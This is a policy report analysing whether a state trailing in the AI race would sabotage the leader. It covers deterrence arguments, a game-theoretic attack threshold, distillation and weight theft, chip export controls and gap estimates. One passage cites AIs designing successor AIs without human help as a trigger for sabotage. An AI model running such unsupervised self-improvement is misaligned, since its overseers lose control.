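Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would still push frightened governments towards early attacks, and that agreed warnings and inspections would at least give those governments steps to take before attacking.

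Hendrycks and Khoja do not accept that a threat needs an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja do name one activity that would clearly justify sabotage, which is using a huge number of AIs to design the next generation of AI without human help. They argue that threats would slow down even a leader that refused to stop, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. Rivals would also learn what the leader was planning when it decided to fortify its data centres.

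This last argument does not fully answer RAND's point. If the leader thinks superintelligence is worth almost any sacrifice, increasing the sacrifice required only delays the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do not believe a state would, in practice, continue regardless of the sacrifice if it expected so firm a response. That is a judgement about how much the leader would risk, and Delaney makes it with less confidence, giving the third premise a 60% probability.

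### When the gap is only a few months

Another objection bears directly on whether a rival would follow or attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, questions whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the paper argues that the two countries are probably only months apart in AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months is reassuring only while AI progresses at its present speed. The first country to fully automate its AI research might reach superintelligence and leave the other far behind. If automation made research ten times faster and the follower achieved it five months after the leader, the leader would by then have made more than four years of progress at the old rate. The leading AI companies are planning for such automation, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can base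 its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

The reply shows that today's gap may not stay small, but it does not show that the gap would become decisive. They also respond to critics who fear that superintelligence could arrive within days or weeks of full automation, leaving no time for sabotage, by saying that most projections allow months or years. But in that time, a follower five months behind might automate its own research too. A slower process gives rivals more time to attack but less need to. Their case is strongest if the leader's progress is slow enough for rivals to notice and interrupt, but too fast for them to match.

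### Following as a gamble with survival

On this view, a follower that waits depends on things it does not control. It must be able to keep copying the leader's models even when the leader has strong reason to protect them. It must also notice when runaway progress begins, although satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it. Finally, the leader must keep control of systems that it may not understand.

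A follower may also lose the option to attack at about the time it discovers that it needs it, because a leader with a decisive advantage could protect its data centres or disable the follower's means of attacking them. A government that thinks following is 90% likely to work is accepting a 10% chance of losing its independence for good. If it ranks survival above all else, it might prefer to start sabotaging while it still can. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of either sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

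But attacking a nuclear power is a gamble with survival too. The argument supports attacking only if the follower expects to keep the attack limited and would be helpless later if it held back. Fearon, who supplied the theory, doubts the second condition. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation, and that the prospect of a rival's "wonder weapons" does not justify a pre-emptive attack. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A follower that expected its arsenal to keep protecting it in the same way could accept peace after losing the race.

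## The conditions under which following is better than attacking

A government's decision to attack the leader depends on several separate judgements, not only on whether it thinks the leader is about to gain lasting dominance. It could believe so and still not attack because it expected sabotage to fail, or think dominance unlikely and attack anyway because sabotage seemed safe and seemed to need few resources. Two researchers at RAND have tried to list these judgements.

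### What pushes a state towards attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set the technical questions aside and ask what rapid progress towards AGI would do to the chance of war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- **The expected shift in power.** This includes how large the shift will be, how fast it will come and how long it will last.
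- **The effectiveness of each preventive strategy.** A cyberattack and a missile strike may have very different chances of stopping a programme.
- **The cost of each strategy.**
- **How inevitable conflict seems.** Conflict includes war, but also excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash find that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger increases further if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its advantage for a long time. A follower has reason to wait if it expects a huge advantage to be brief, because it can plan to endure it, or if it expects a lasting advantage to build up over twenty years, because it has time to respond. It has neither reason if it expects the advantage to be huge, sudden and lasting.

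Before attacking, leaders must also think that force would help. Burdette and Demelash suggest that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and believed they could prevent it without starting a general war that would ruin them anyway. Clark concludes that much depends on whether leaders believe in transformative AI. Those who expect it to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces will feel they have time to catch up.

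RAND has seen something similar in exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and people in an exercise don't face real consequences, but the participants' beliefs about the technology did affect what they recommended.

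The final version of Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* nevertheless examines three scenarios and finds a low probability of war in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, so the leader may be more likely to attack than a follower. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a follower would have to start a conflict based on a forecast.

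That finding complicates the case for following, because a follower can't count on catching up if it expects the leader to attack as soon as the gap is nearly closed.

### Attack in models of technology races

Several mathematical models of technology races don't include attack as an option. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B from adopting what the winner has made. The closer B is to A, the less a country loses by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also lets the loser benefit somewhat from the winner's technology. In these models, though, a country that expects to lose can only speed up, slow down or stop.

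Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, set attack aside in order to study accidents, but their model is useful for thinking about it. Each state has a performance level k, and state 1 wins the race with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0.5, a state that is one unit ahead has a 62% chance of winning. If m is 3, the same lead gives it a 95% chance. A follower therefore needs to know how much a lead matters as well as how large it is.

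Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information about rivals can reduce or increase the risk of an accident. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close neglect safety to win. If the follower could attack, the same information might have the opposite effect, because a follower that learned it was hopelessly behind would have a reason to turn to sabotage, while one that learned it was close would have a reason to keep following. Publishing accurate measures of each country's progress could therefore make accidents less likely and attacks more likely.

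In a model by Bas and Coe, a strong state receives unreliable intelligence about a weaker state's weapons programme. The estimated time until the programme succeeds predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. In AI, the potential attacker would be the state that is behind, but it too might tolerate a rival's programme for years and attack only when the programme seemed nearly complete.

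*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts by modelling sabotage between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by harming the other whatever the other does, although both would gain more by cooperating. The outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable, while adding shared dangers such as misaligned AI can make cooperation possible. The result for repeated play is surprising, since fear of future punishment often helps players to cooperate. But the basic result depends on sabotage being worthwhile whatever the rival does, which may not be true for a follower that gains a lot by copying or fears war.

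Fear of war has a clear effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is a cost that the attacker pays either way. If D is 100 and I is negligible, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize worth 100. If the chance of success is only 10%, the prize must be worth 900. In the paper's AGI race, by contrast, the expected cost of a disaster does not restrain anyone, because a state that waits does nothing to make the disaster less likely. A follower deciding whether to bomb data centres is in a position more like the nuclear standoff, since it can avoid retaliation by holding back.

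Patell and Guest come closest to the follower's problem. In one of their games, the leader is peaceful today but might turn aggressive by the time it has a decisive advantage. The follower refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c / V_B,

where p is the chance that the leader turns aggressive, c is what a preventive conflict would cost the follower, and V_B is what it would lose if the leader used its advantage against it. If being dominated is ten times as bad as a preventive conflict, the follower should attack whenever it puts p above 10%. That is a low threshold, partly because an attack in this game always works and the follower has nothing to gain from copying.

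### A simple model of the choice

The following model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It extends the same reasoning to attacks that may fail and to followers that benefit from the leader's work.

Let near parity with the leader be worth 1 to the follower, subjugation 0, and war −W. Four other quantities matter:

- q is the chance that the leader becomes dominant, and subjugates the follower, if the follower leaves it alone.
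- g is the benefit of continuing to copy the leader.
- s is the chance that an attack removes the danger.
- e is the chance that an attack leads to war. (It has nothing to do with the constant in the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues.)

In Burdette and Demelash's terms, q reflects the expected shift in power and how inevitable conflict seems, s is the effectiveness of attack, and e, W and g together determine its cost.

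A follower that leaves the leader alone keeps near parity with probability 1 − q, and it also gets the benefit of copying. Following is therefore worth

1 − q + g.

A follower that attacks gives up the copying. With probability e it gets a war. Otherwise it is subjugated only if the attack fails and the leader then becomes dominant, which has probability (1 − s)q. Attacking is worth

(1 − e)(1 − (1 − s)q) − eW.

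Attack is better when the second expression is larger than the first. Moving everything that contains q to one side gives

q(1 − (1 − e)(1 − s)) > g + e(1 + W),

so the follower should attack when q is above the threshold

q* = (g + e(1 + W)) / (1 − (1 − e)(1 − s)).

The numerator is what the follower gives up by attacking, which is the benefit of copying plus the risk of exchanging near parity for war. The denominator is the share of the danger of subjugation that an attack removes. The threshold is high when the follower would give up a lot by attacking and remove little of that danger. If the threshold is above 1, attacking is never better, because q is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

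### Three cases

Suppose that W is 5, so war is much worse than subjugation. Suppose also that covert sabotage has a 30% chance of removing the danger and a 2% chance of starting a war, and that copying is worth 0.1. The numerator is then 0.1 + 0.02 × 6 = 0.22 and the denominator is 1 − 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.314, which gives a threshold of about 0.70.

| Case | s | e | g | Threshold q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
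| Covert sabotage, with copying still valuable | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 | about 0.70 |
| Covert sabotage, with nothing left to copy | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0 | about 0.38 |
| Open strikes, with copying still valuable | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 2.17, so never |

A government that put the danger at 50% would value following at 0.60, covert sabotage at 0.54 and open strikes at −0.40, so it would choose to follow by a small margin. If it raised its estimate to 80%, it would value following at 0.30 and sabotage at 0.33, and would switch to sabotage.

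Open strikes are a poor option because they risk war. Even a strike that was certain to destroy the leader's programme would not be worth a 20% chance of war. A strike with a 50% chance of success could make sense only if the chance of war were below about 7%. Close to that limit, the government would have to be almost sure that the leader would otherwise become dominant to justify the strike. If the chance of war were only 2%, the government would need to put the probability of the leader becoming dominant above about 43%.

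This conclusion depends on how bad the government thinks war would be. Leaders who expected to lose power, and perhaps their lives, in either case might consider war about as bad as subjugation. W would then be 0, and the threshold for open strikes would fall to 0.5. At any W below 1.5, open strikes become the better choice at some level of danger. Predictions that a nuclear-armed follower would never bomb data centres therefore depend on an assumption about its leaders' values as well as on the balance of forces.

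The model also helps explain why Patell and Guest's threshold is so much lower. If sabotage always worked and copying was worth nothing, the formula would reduce to e(1 + W), which is their ratio of the loss from attacking to the loss from being dominated. With the same 2% risk of war, the threshold would be 0.12. It rises to 0.38 if sabotage works only 30% of the time, and to 0.70 if the follower also has something worth copying. Much of the disagreement about whether a rival would attack could come from assumptions about how often sabotage works and how much copying is worth, rather than about superintelligence.

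Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries' independence. A government that put the probabilities of these at 60%, 70% and 50% respectively would get a q of 21%, which is below every threshold in the table. It might lower the figure further if it expected to catch up later, since the leader's dominance would then be temporary. A government has to be fairly pessimistic on all three points before even covert sabotage looks better than following.

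### When the leader stops the copying

Suppose a government puts q at 0.5 and its threshold for attacking is 0.70, so it follows. The leader then secures its laboratories, blocks distillation and stops publishing research, leaving nothing to copy. The threshold falls to 0.38, below q, so the government now has a reason to sabotage the leader even though it thinks the leader is no more dangerous than before.

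The follower may also decide that the leader has become more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI, distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In the model, the follower starts six months behind, and its catch-up time depends on diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to the follower. A follower that lost access to those advances could have the same calendar lag but need much longer to catch up. If losing access also raised its estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.6, q and the threshold would both have moved towards attack.

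Isolation might eventually lower q again by pushing the follower to build up its own AI industry, but the follower immediately loses the ability to copy the leader.

A leader that wants to stop the copying can offset the added risk of attack by making sabotage less effective. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress towards AGI does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. If these measures halved the chance of successful sabotage from 30% to 15%, the threshold when the rival has nothing left to copy would rise from 0.38 to about 0.72, slightly above where it stood before the leader closed its laboratories. If the rival could also continue copying, the threshold would exceed 1. A leader would therefore be safer if it protected its infrastructure before it cut off its rival, or at least at the same time.

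*Against racing to AGI* considers the possibility that AI could help developers reliably prevent cyberattacks. Overt strikes would then be the follower's main way to stop the leader. A government that feared war would keep following, but one that had decided to act whatever the consequences would no longer have the milder option of a cyberattack.

### Following first and attacking later

All of these quantities change over time. Early in a race, the leader's models are useful and not very threatening, so g is high and q is low. If AI research becomes automated, the leader may keep its best systems for its own use instead of selling access to them. Its rivals would then have less to copy and more reason to fear it. A state could follow for ten years and attack in the eleventh without any change in its aims, its leaders or its view of the rival. Its earlier patience would have been sincere,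 because following was the better choice at the time.

Uncertainty gives a follower another reason to wait. A RAND paper (its abstract reposted by an Argentine military faculty as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*) suggests that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is. Both effects appear in the model once the follower can wait.

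A government might think q is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9 and expect to learn which within a year. Its average estimate would be 0.75, slightly above the threshold of 0.70. This example assumes that the leader will not become dominant during the year.

| Plan | Value to the follower |
|---|---|
| Never attack | 0.35 |
| Sabotage now | 0.37 |
| Wait a year, then sabotage only if q is 0.9 | 0.38 |
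| Wait a year, but find sabotage only half as likely to work | 0.35 |

Waiting is best if sabotage will still work next year, because the government might learn that it has no need to attack. If the leader is quickly improving its defences, waiting is worse than attacking now. The differences are small, as expected so near the threshold, but they show that the same uncertainty can lead the government either to wait or to attack now. A leader that announced a plan to fortify its data centres next year might therefore provoke an attack before the work was done.

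The sequence also requires the follower to notice the change in time. Delaney thinks that if AI took months to years to advance to superintelligence, China could probably see what was happening and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch it off guard, although Delaney would find that surprising given how steady progress has been. A follower that trusts this judgement can wait for clear evidence, while one that doesn't may prefer to act on weaker signs, with a greater risk of attacking over a false alarm.

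Following can also prepare a state to attack later. A follower that studies the leader's models and methods learns which laboratories matter, and its spies can switch to sabotage. This knowledge raises s while g is still high. If both rise together, the threshold can fall even though copying has become more valuable.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that sabotage ends all copying. In practice, much of the copying would continue as long as the leader did not discover the sabotage or could not tell who did it. If the follower kept half the benefit of copying, the threshold for covert sabotage would fall from 0.70 to about 0.54. A follower confident of staying hidden would have even less reason to choose between copying and sabotage.

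A failed attack may also teach the attacker something. Suppose the follower can try sabotage up to three times, stopping if it succeeds or war breaks out, with the same odds each time. The threshold falls from 0.70 to about 0.53, because the follower loses the benefit of copying only once but gets several chances to remove the danger. The odds would probably change, however, because the victim also learns from a failed attack and may repair the weakness or retaliate.

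The government's estimates may be wrong. A follower that believes sabotage will work 60% of the time, when the true figure is 30%, will use a threshold of 0.36 instead of 0.70. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect such errors. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and current methods of measuring them are imprecise. Two governments may look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a confrontation. One of them may not know that a cyberattack by its rival has already compromised its own systems.

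Governments also contain factions with different interests. A security service might get the credit for successful sabotage and lose nothing when copying stops, so for it g is close to 0. Technology companies that rely on the leader's models would bear most of that loss. Even if both agreed on every fact and put q at 0.5, the service would favour sabotage and the companies would oppose it. The decision might then depend on which of them the government's leaders listened to.

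A race with several followers is harder to analyse. If China sabotaged the American programme, Russia would benefit without sharing the risk, so each might wait for the other to act. An attacker would also have to consider whether a third country would take the lead while the United States recovered, replacing one danger with another. But more followers also mean more potential attackers. If three states each had an independent 10% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 27%, and the leader might not know which of them to blame.

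## Whether a follower can keep up

A follower gains from the leader's work only if that work arrives soon enough to be useful and the follower has the means to use it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources of Chinese AI capability into homegrown and US-derived. The homegrown sources are China's own chips, talent and data. The US-derived sources are smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, staff who return from American laboratories, practice tasks that Chinese developers buy for training, and the American models those developers use in their work. Washington can hope to cut off only the US-derived sources.

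The division is not always clear in practice. If engineers in Beijing find a better way to train a model on a few thousand smuggled American chips, the result depends on both their own research and American technology.

### Papers, open models and people

A research paper can describe a more efficient way to build a model, and a competent team anywhere can try it within weeks. The paper usually leaves out the training data, the code and the many ideas that failed. A leader can stop publishing, but its companies then learn less from one another. New products will still show rivals what is possible, as OpenAI's first reasoning model did for DeepSeek.

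Open weights give a follower a finished model, but not the data or the method for making a better one. American companies withhold even the finished model by keeping their best weights private, but this does China little harm now that its own companies publish the strongest open models. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected the 3-trillion-parameter model to become the best open model in the world once Moonshot released its weights in November.

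Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as why a big training run collapsed or which promising idea failed. They can't take their old employer's data centres, and what they know goes out of date quickly. At present the leader attracts more of these researchers. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang notes that American laboratories draw many researchers from China with higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues. Washington can limit how much knowledge leaves with them by making it easy for them to stay. Visa restrictions meant to protect secrets could instead send people who know those secrets back to China.

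### How distillation works

In distillation, the model that answers the questions is the teacher, and the model that trains on the answers is the student. A developer who wanted to improve a student's programming might proceed like this:

1. Collect many thousands of programming problems.
2. Ask the teacher to solve each one and explain its steps.
3. Run the solutions and throw away those that fail.
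4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers, one word at a time.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the word at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that word given the problem and the earlier words. If the student assigns the teacher's next word a probability of 10%, that word adds about 2.3 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 80%, the word adds about 0.2.

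Training a model on a stronger model's answers takes less computing than teaching it the same skill from scratch, mainly because the stronger model, or teacher, has already done the searching. Developers teach models to reason largely by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A weak model that succeeds once in 500 attempts needs about 500 to produce one good example, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. The teacher's worked solutions also provide more feedback. A student that learns only whether its final answer was right gets one piece of feedback per attempt, but a student trained on a 2,000-word solution gets feedback on every word.

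However, the student learns only what the teacher's answers to the questions show. It must already be fairly capable when it starts, so the follower still has to pay for its basic training. A small student may also copy the teacher's style without gaining all of its skill.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example of uneven copying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found K3 far behind the newest frontier models at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the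 weakness. That would make sense if American models refuse many requests for exploits, leaving few answers to copy. But in December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor had matched an American model from June in three new simulated networks.

### How much Chinese developers distil

The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne carried in November 2026, describes several projects. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. In 2025 Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before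 training smaller models. In February 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should work together on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is appealing because the result of one expensive query to an American model can be used repeatedly.

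These documents show that distillation has become routine in Chinese industry, but not how much it contributed to China's best models. Each project taught a particular skill to an existing model, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old by the time of the Meituan paper. A company secretly copying the newest American model would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. The practice also extends beyond commerce. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train military systems.

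American companies have published figures on secret copying, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, collects them. Anthropic says four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with its model Claude, and its disclosures mention about 49,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
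|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Alibaba's exchanges ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and averaged about 640,000 a day. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release. These counts cover different periods, and all of them come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

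The number of exchanges does not match the quality of the models very well. DeepSeek had by far the fewest, yet Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that its V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by that spring. DeepSeek may have preferred to distil a different company's models. OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil frontier models, according to Caixin Global (2026).

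Caixin also reports an allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched only 37 days before K3 appeared. If the allegation is true, Moonshot copied some of the leader's skill into a finished product in about five weeks, probably in the last stages of training.

Observers disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. In September, three US security agencies called it the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A US official told Reuters it was the main reason the gap with the US had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with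 the US* (2026) also cites analysts who credit Chinese efficiency for some of the progress. SCSP accepts that the engineering gains are real but warns that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of copying.

American companies can look for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and show customers less of a model's reasoning. But they can't fully prevent distillation while they sell access, because any answer a customer buys could become training data. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judges current defences insufficient. A bill to identify and punish foreign distillers passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April. Diplomacy has achieved less. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. Still, tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation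 deserves particular attention because its effect is plausibly large and it is relatively fixable.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

Stealing a model's weights would give a follower more than distillation does, including skills that nobody had thought to ask about, and would save it the whole cost of training. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive.

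A follower that steals the leader's weights gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. To build the next model, it would also need the training code, the data and the results of experiments. Knowledge of the leader's methods might therefore be more useful than the weights in the long run, and it is harder to guard because an employee can remember much of it.

The leader can keep its model's weights on a few closely watched machines and limit how much data leaves them. If it let out one gigabyte a day, copying three terabytes of weights would take more than eight years. A limit that tight would not suit a model that answers millions of customers, but it could suit an unreleased model with a few hundred users, the kind a follower would most want to steal.

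A follower that stole a model might not stay close to the leader for long. A participant in the discussion Abu Baker (2026) began in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* recalls that in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, China starts about six months behind, steals an American model and cuts the gap to two months, but a chip shortage then slows its progress. The scenario is fiction, though it was meant as a serious forecast.

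### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the gap are calendar lags. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, when it came out on 23 October 2026. According to the discussion on Abu Baker's page, an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had first passed that score on 23 April, six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

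CAISI runs its own tests and uses a different scale. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights and tested it in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. It then used a statistical method to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, so that it could compare models that had taken different tests. On its scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, a model 400 points weaker has about a 9% chance.

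AISI, the British institute, measures only offensive cyber skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that in July AISI found open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's December tests suggest that the gap has stayed about the same.

| Measured by | Skill | Chinese model | American model at about the same level | Calendar lag |
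|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall. Four to eight months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag in 2026, but the gap looks much smaller on other measures. According to Futurism, Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March on Arena, a ranking of the quality of models' answers. In July, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 had matched American models on benchmarks within days or weeks of their release,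 but doubted that it had really caught up. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another index.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how such disagreements arise. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the Chinese model scored 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On CAISI's own private test, which involved rewriting programs in other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Both models may be near the ceiling of the public test, which would leave little room for a difference to appear. Questions from public tests can also end up in training data, and a developer can prepare a model for the kind of question it expects. The private test may also have been harder. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

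Unreleased models also make the real gap uncertain. Suppose an American company tests a model for three months before selling it, while a Chinese company releases its own two weeks after finishing it. If the releases are six months apart, the models were finished eight and a half months apart. Outsiders rarely know either delay, which also makes it hard for the Chinese government to tell how far behind it is.

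A follower can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a follower six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can. If the doubling time fell to two months, it could handle tasks only an eighth as long.

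### Access to chips

Chips are the easiest channel for the leader to restrict. They give a follower the capacity to train and run models, but not the knowledge of how to do it.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate its capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's page *Huawei Horinger* puts its present capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and its cost at $6.4 billion. The page projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028, which is 74% more computing power for about twice the total cost. Epoch AI infers power use partly from cooling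 equipment, so these figures are approximate, but no plausible error would close the gap with Colossus 2.

Estimates of how far Huawei trails Nvidia in total output vary widely. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's, which implies a much larger gap.

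According to Epoch AI, the gap is hard to close partly because Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also depend on unreliable and poorly documented software. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, although they can train on domestic ones at extra cost.

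Chinese companies have more computing capacity than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

American policy can raise or lower that ratio. CFR estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Washington has instead tightened controls. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, Chinese developers could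 rent Nvidia chips overseas without importing them.

Moonshot reportedly fears that its major releases would come twelve months apart instead of six, which gives some idea of the effect. Suppose that each new model arrives six months behind the frontier and that the company releases nothing in between. The longer gap would then raise its average lag from nine months to twelve, and its maximum lag, just before the next release, from twelve months to eighteen. Updates and rival Chinese releases would keep China's lag below those figures. Moonshot made one such update, K3.1 Pro, by giving K3 more training three months after its launch.

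*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the restrictions on chips and distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Anthropic has argued that closing both channels could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, though it would benefit commercially from such a policy. The next year may show which estimate is better, but it may not show how much distillation contributed, because Washington and the American companies have restricted chips and distillation at about the same time.

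### Methods are easier to copy than chips

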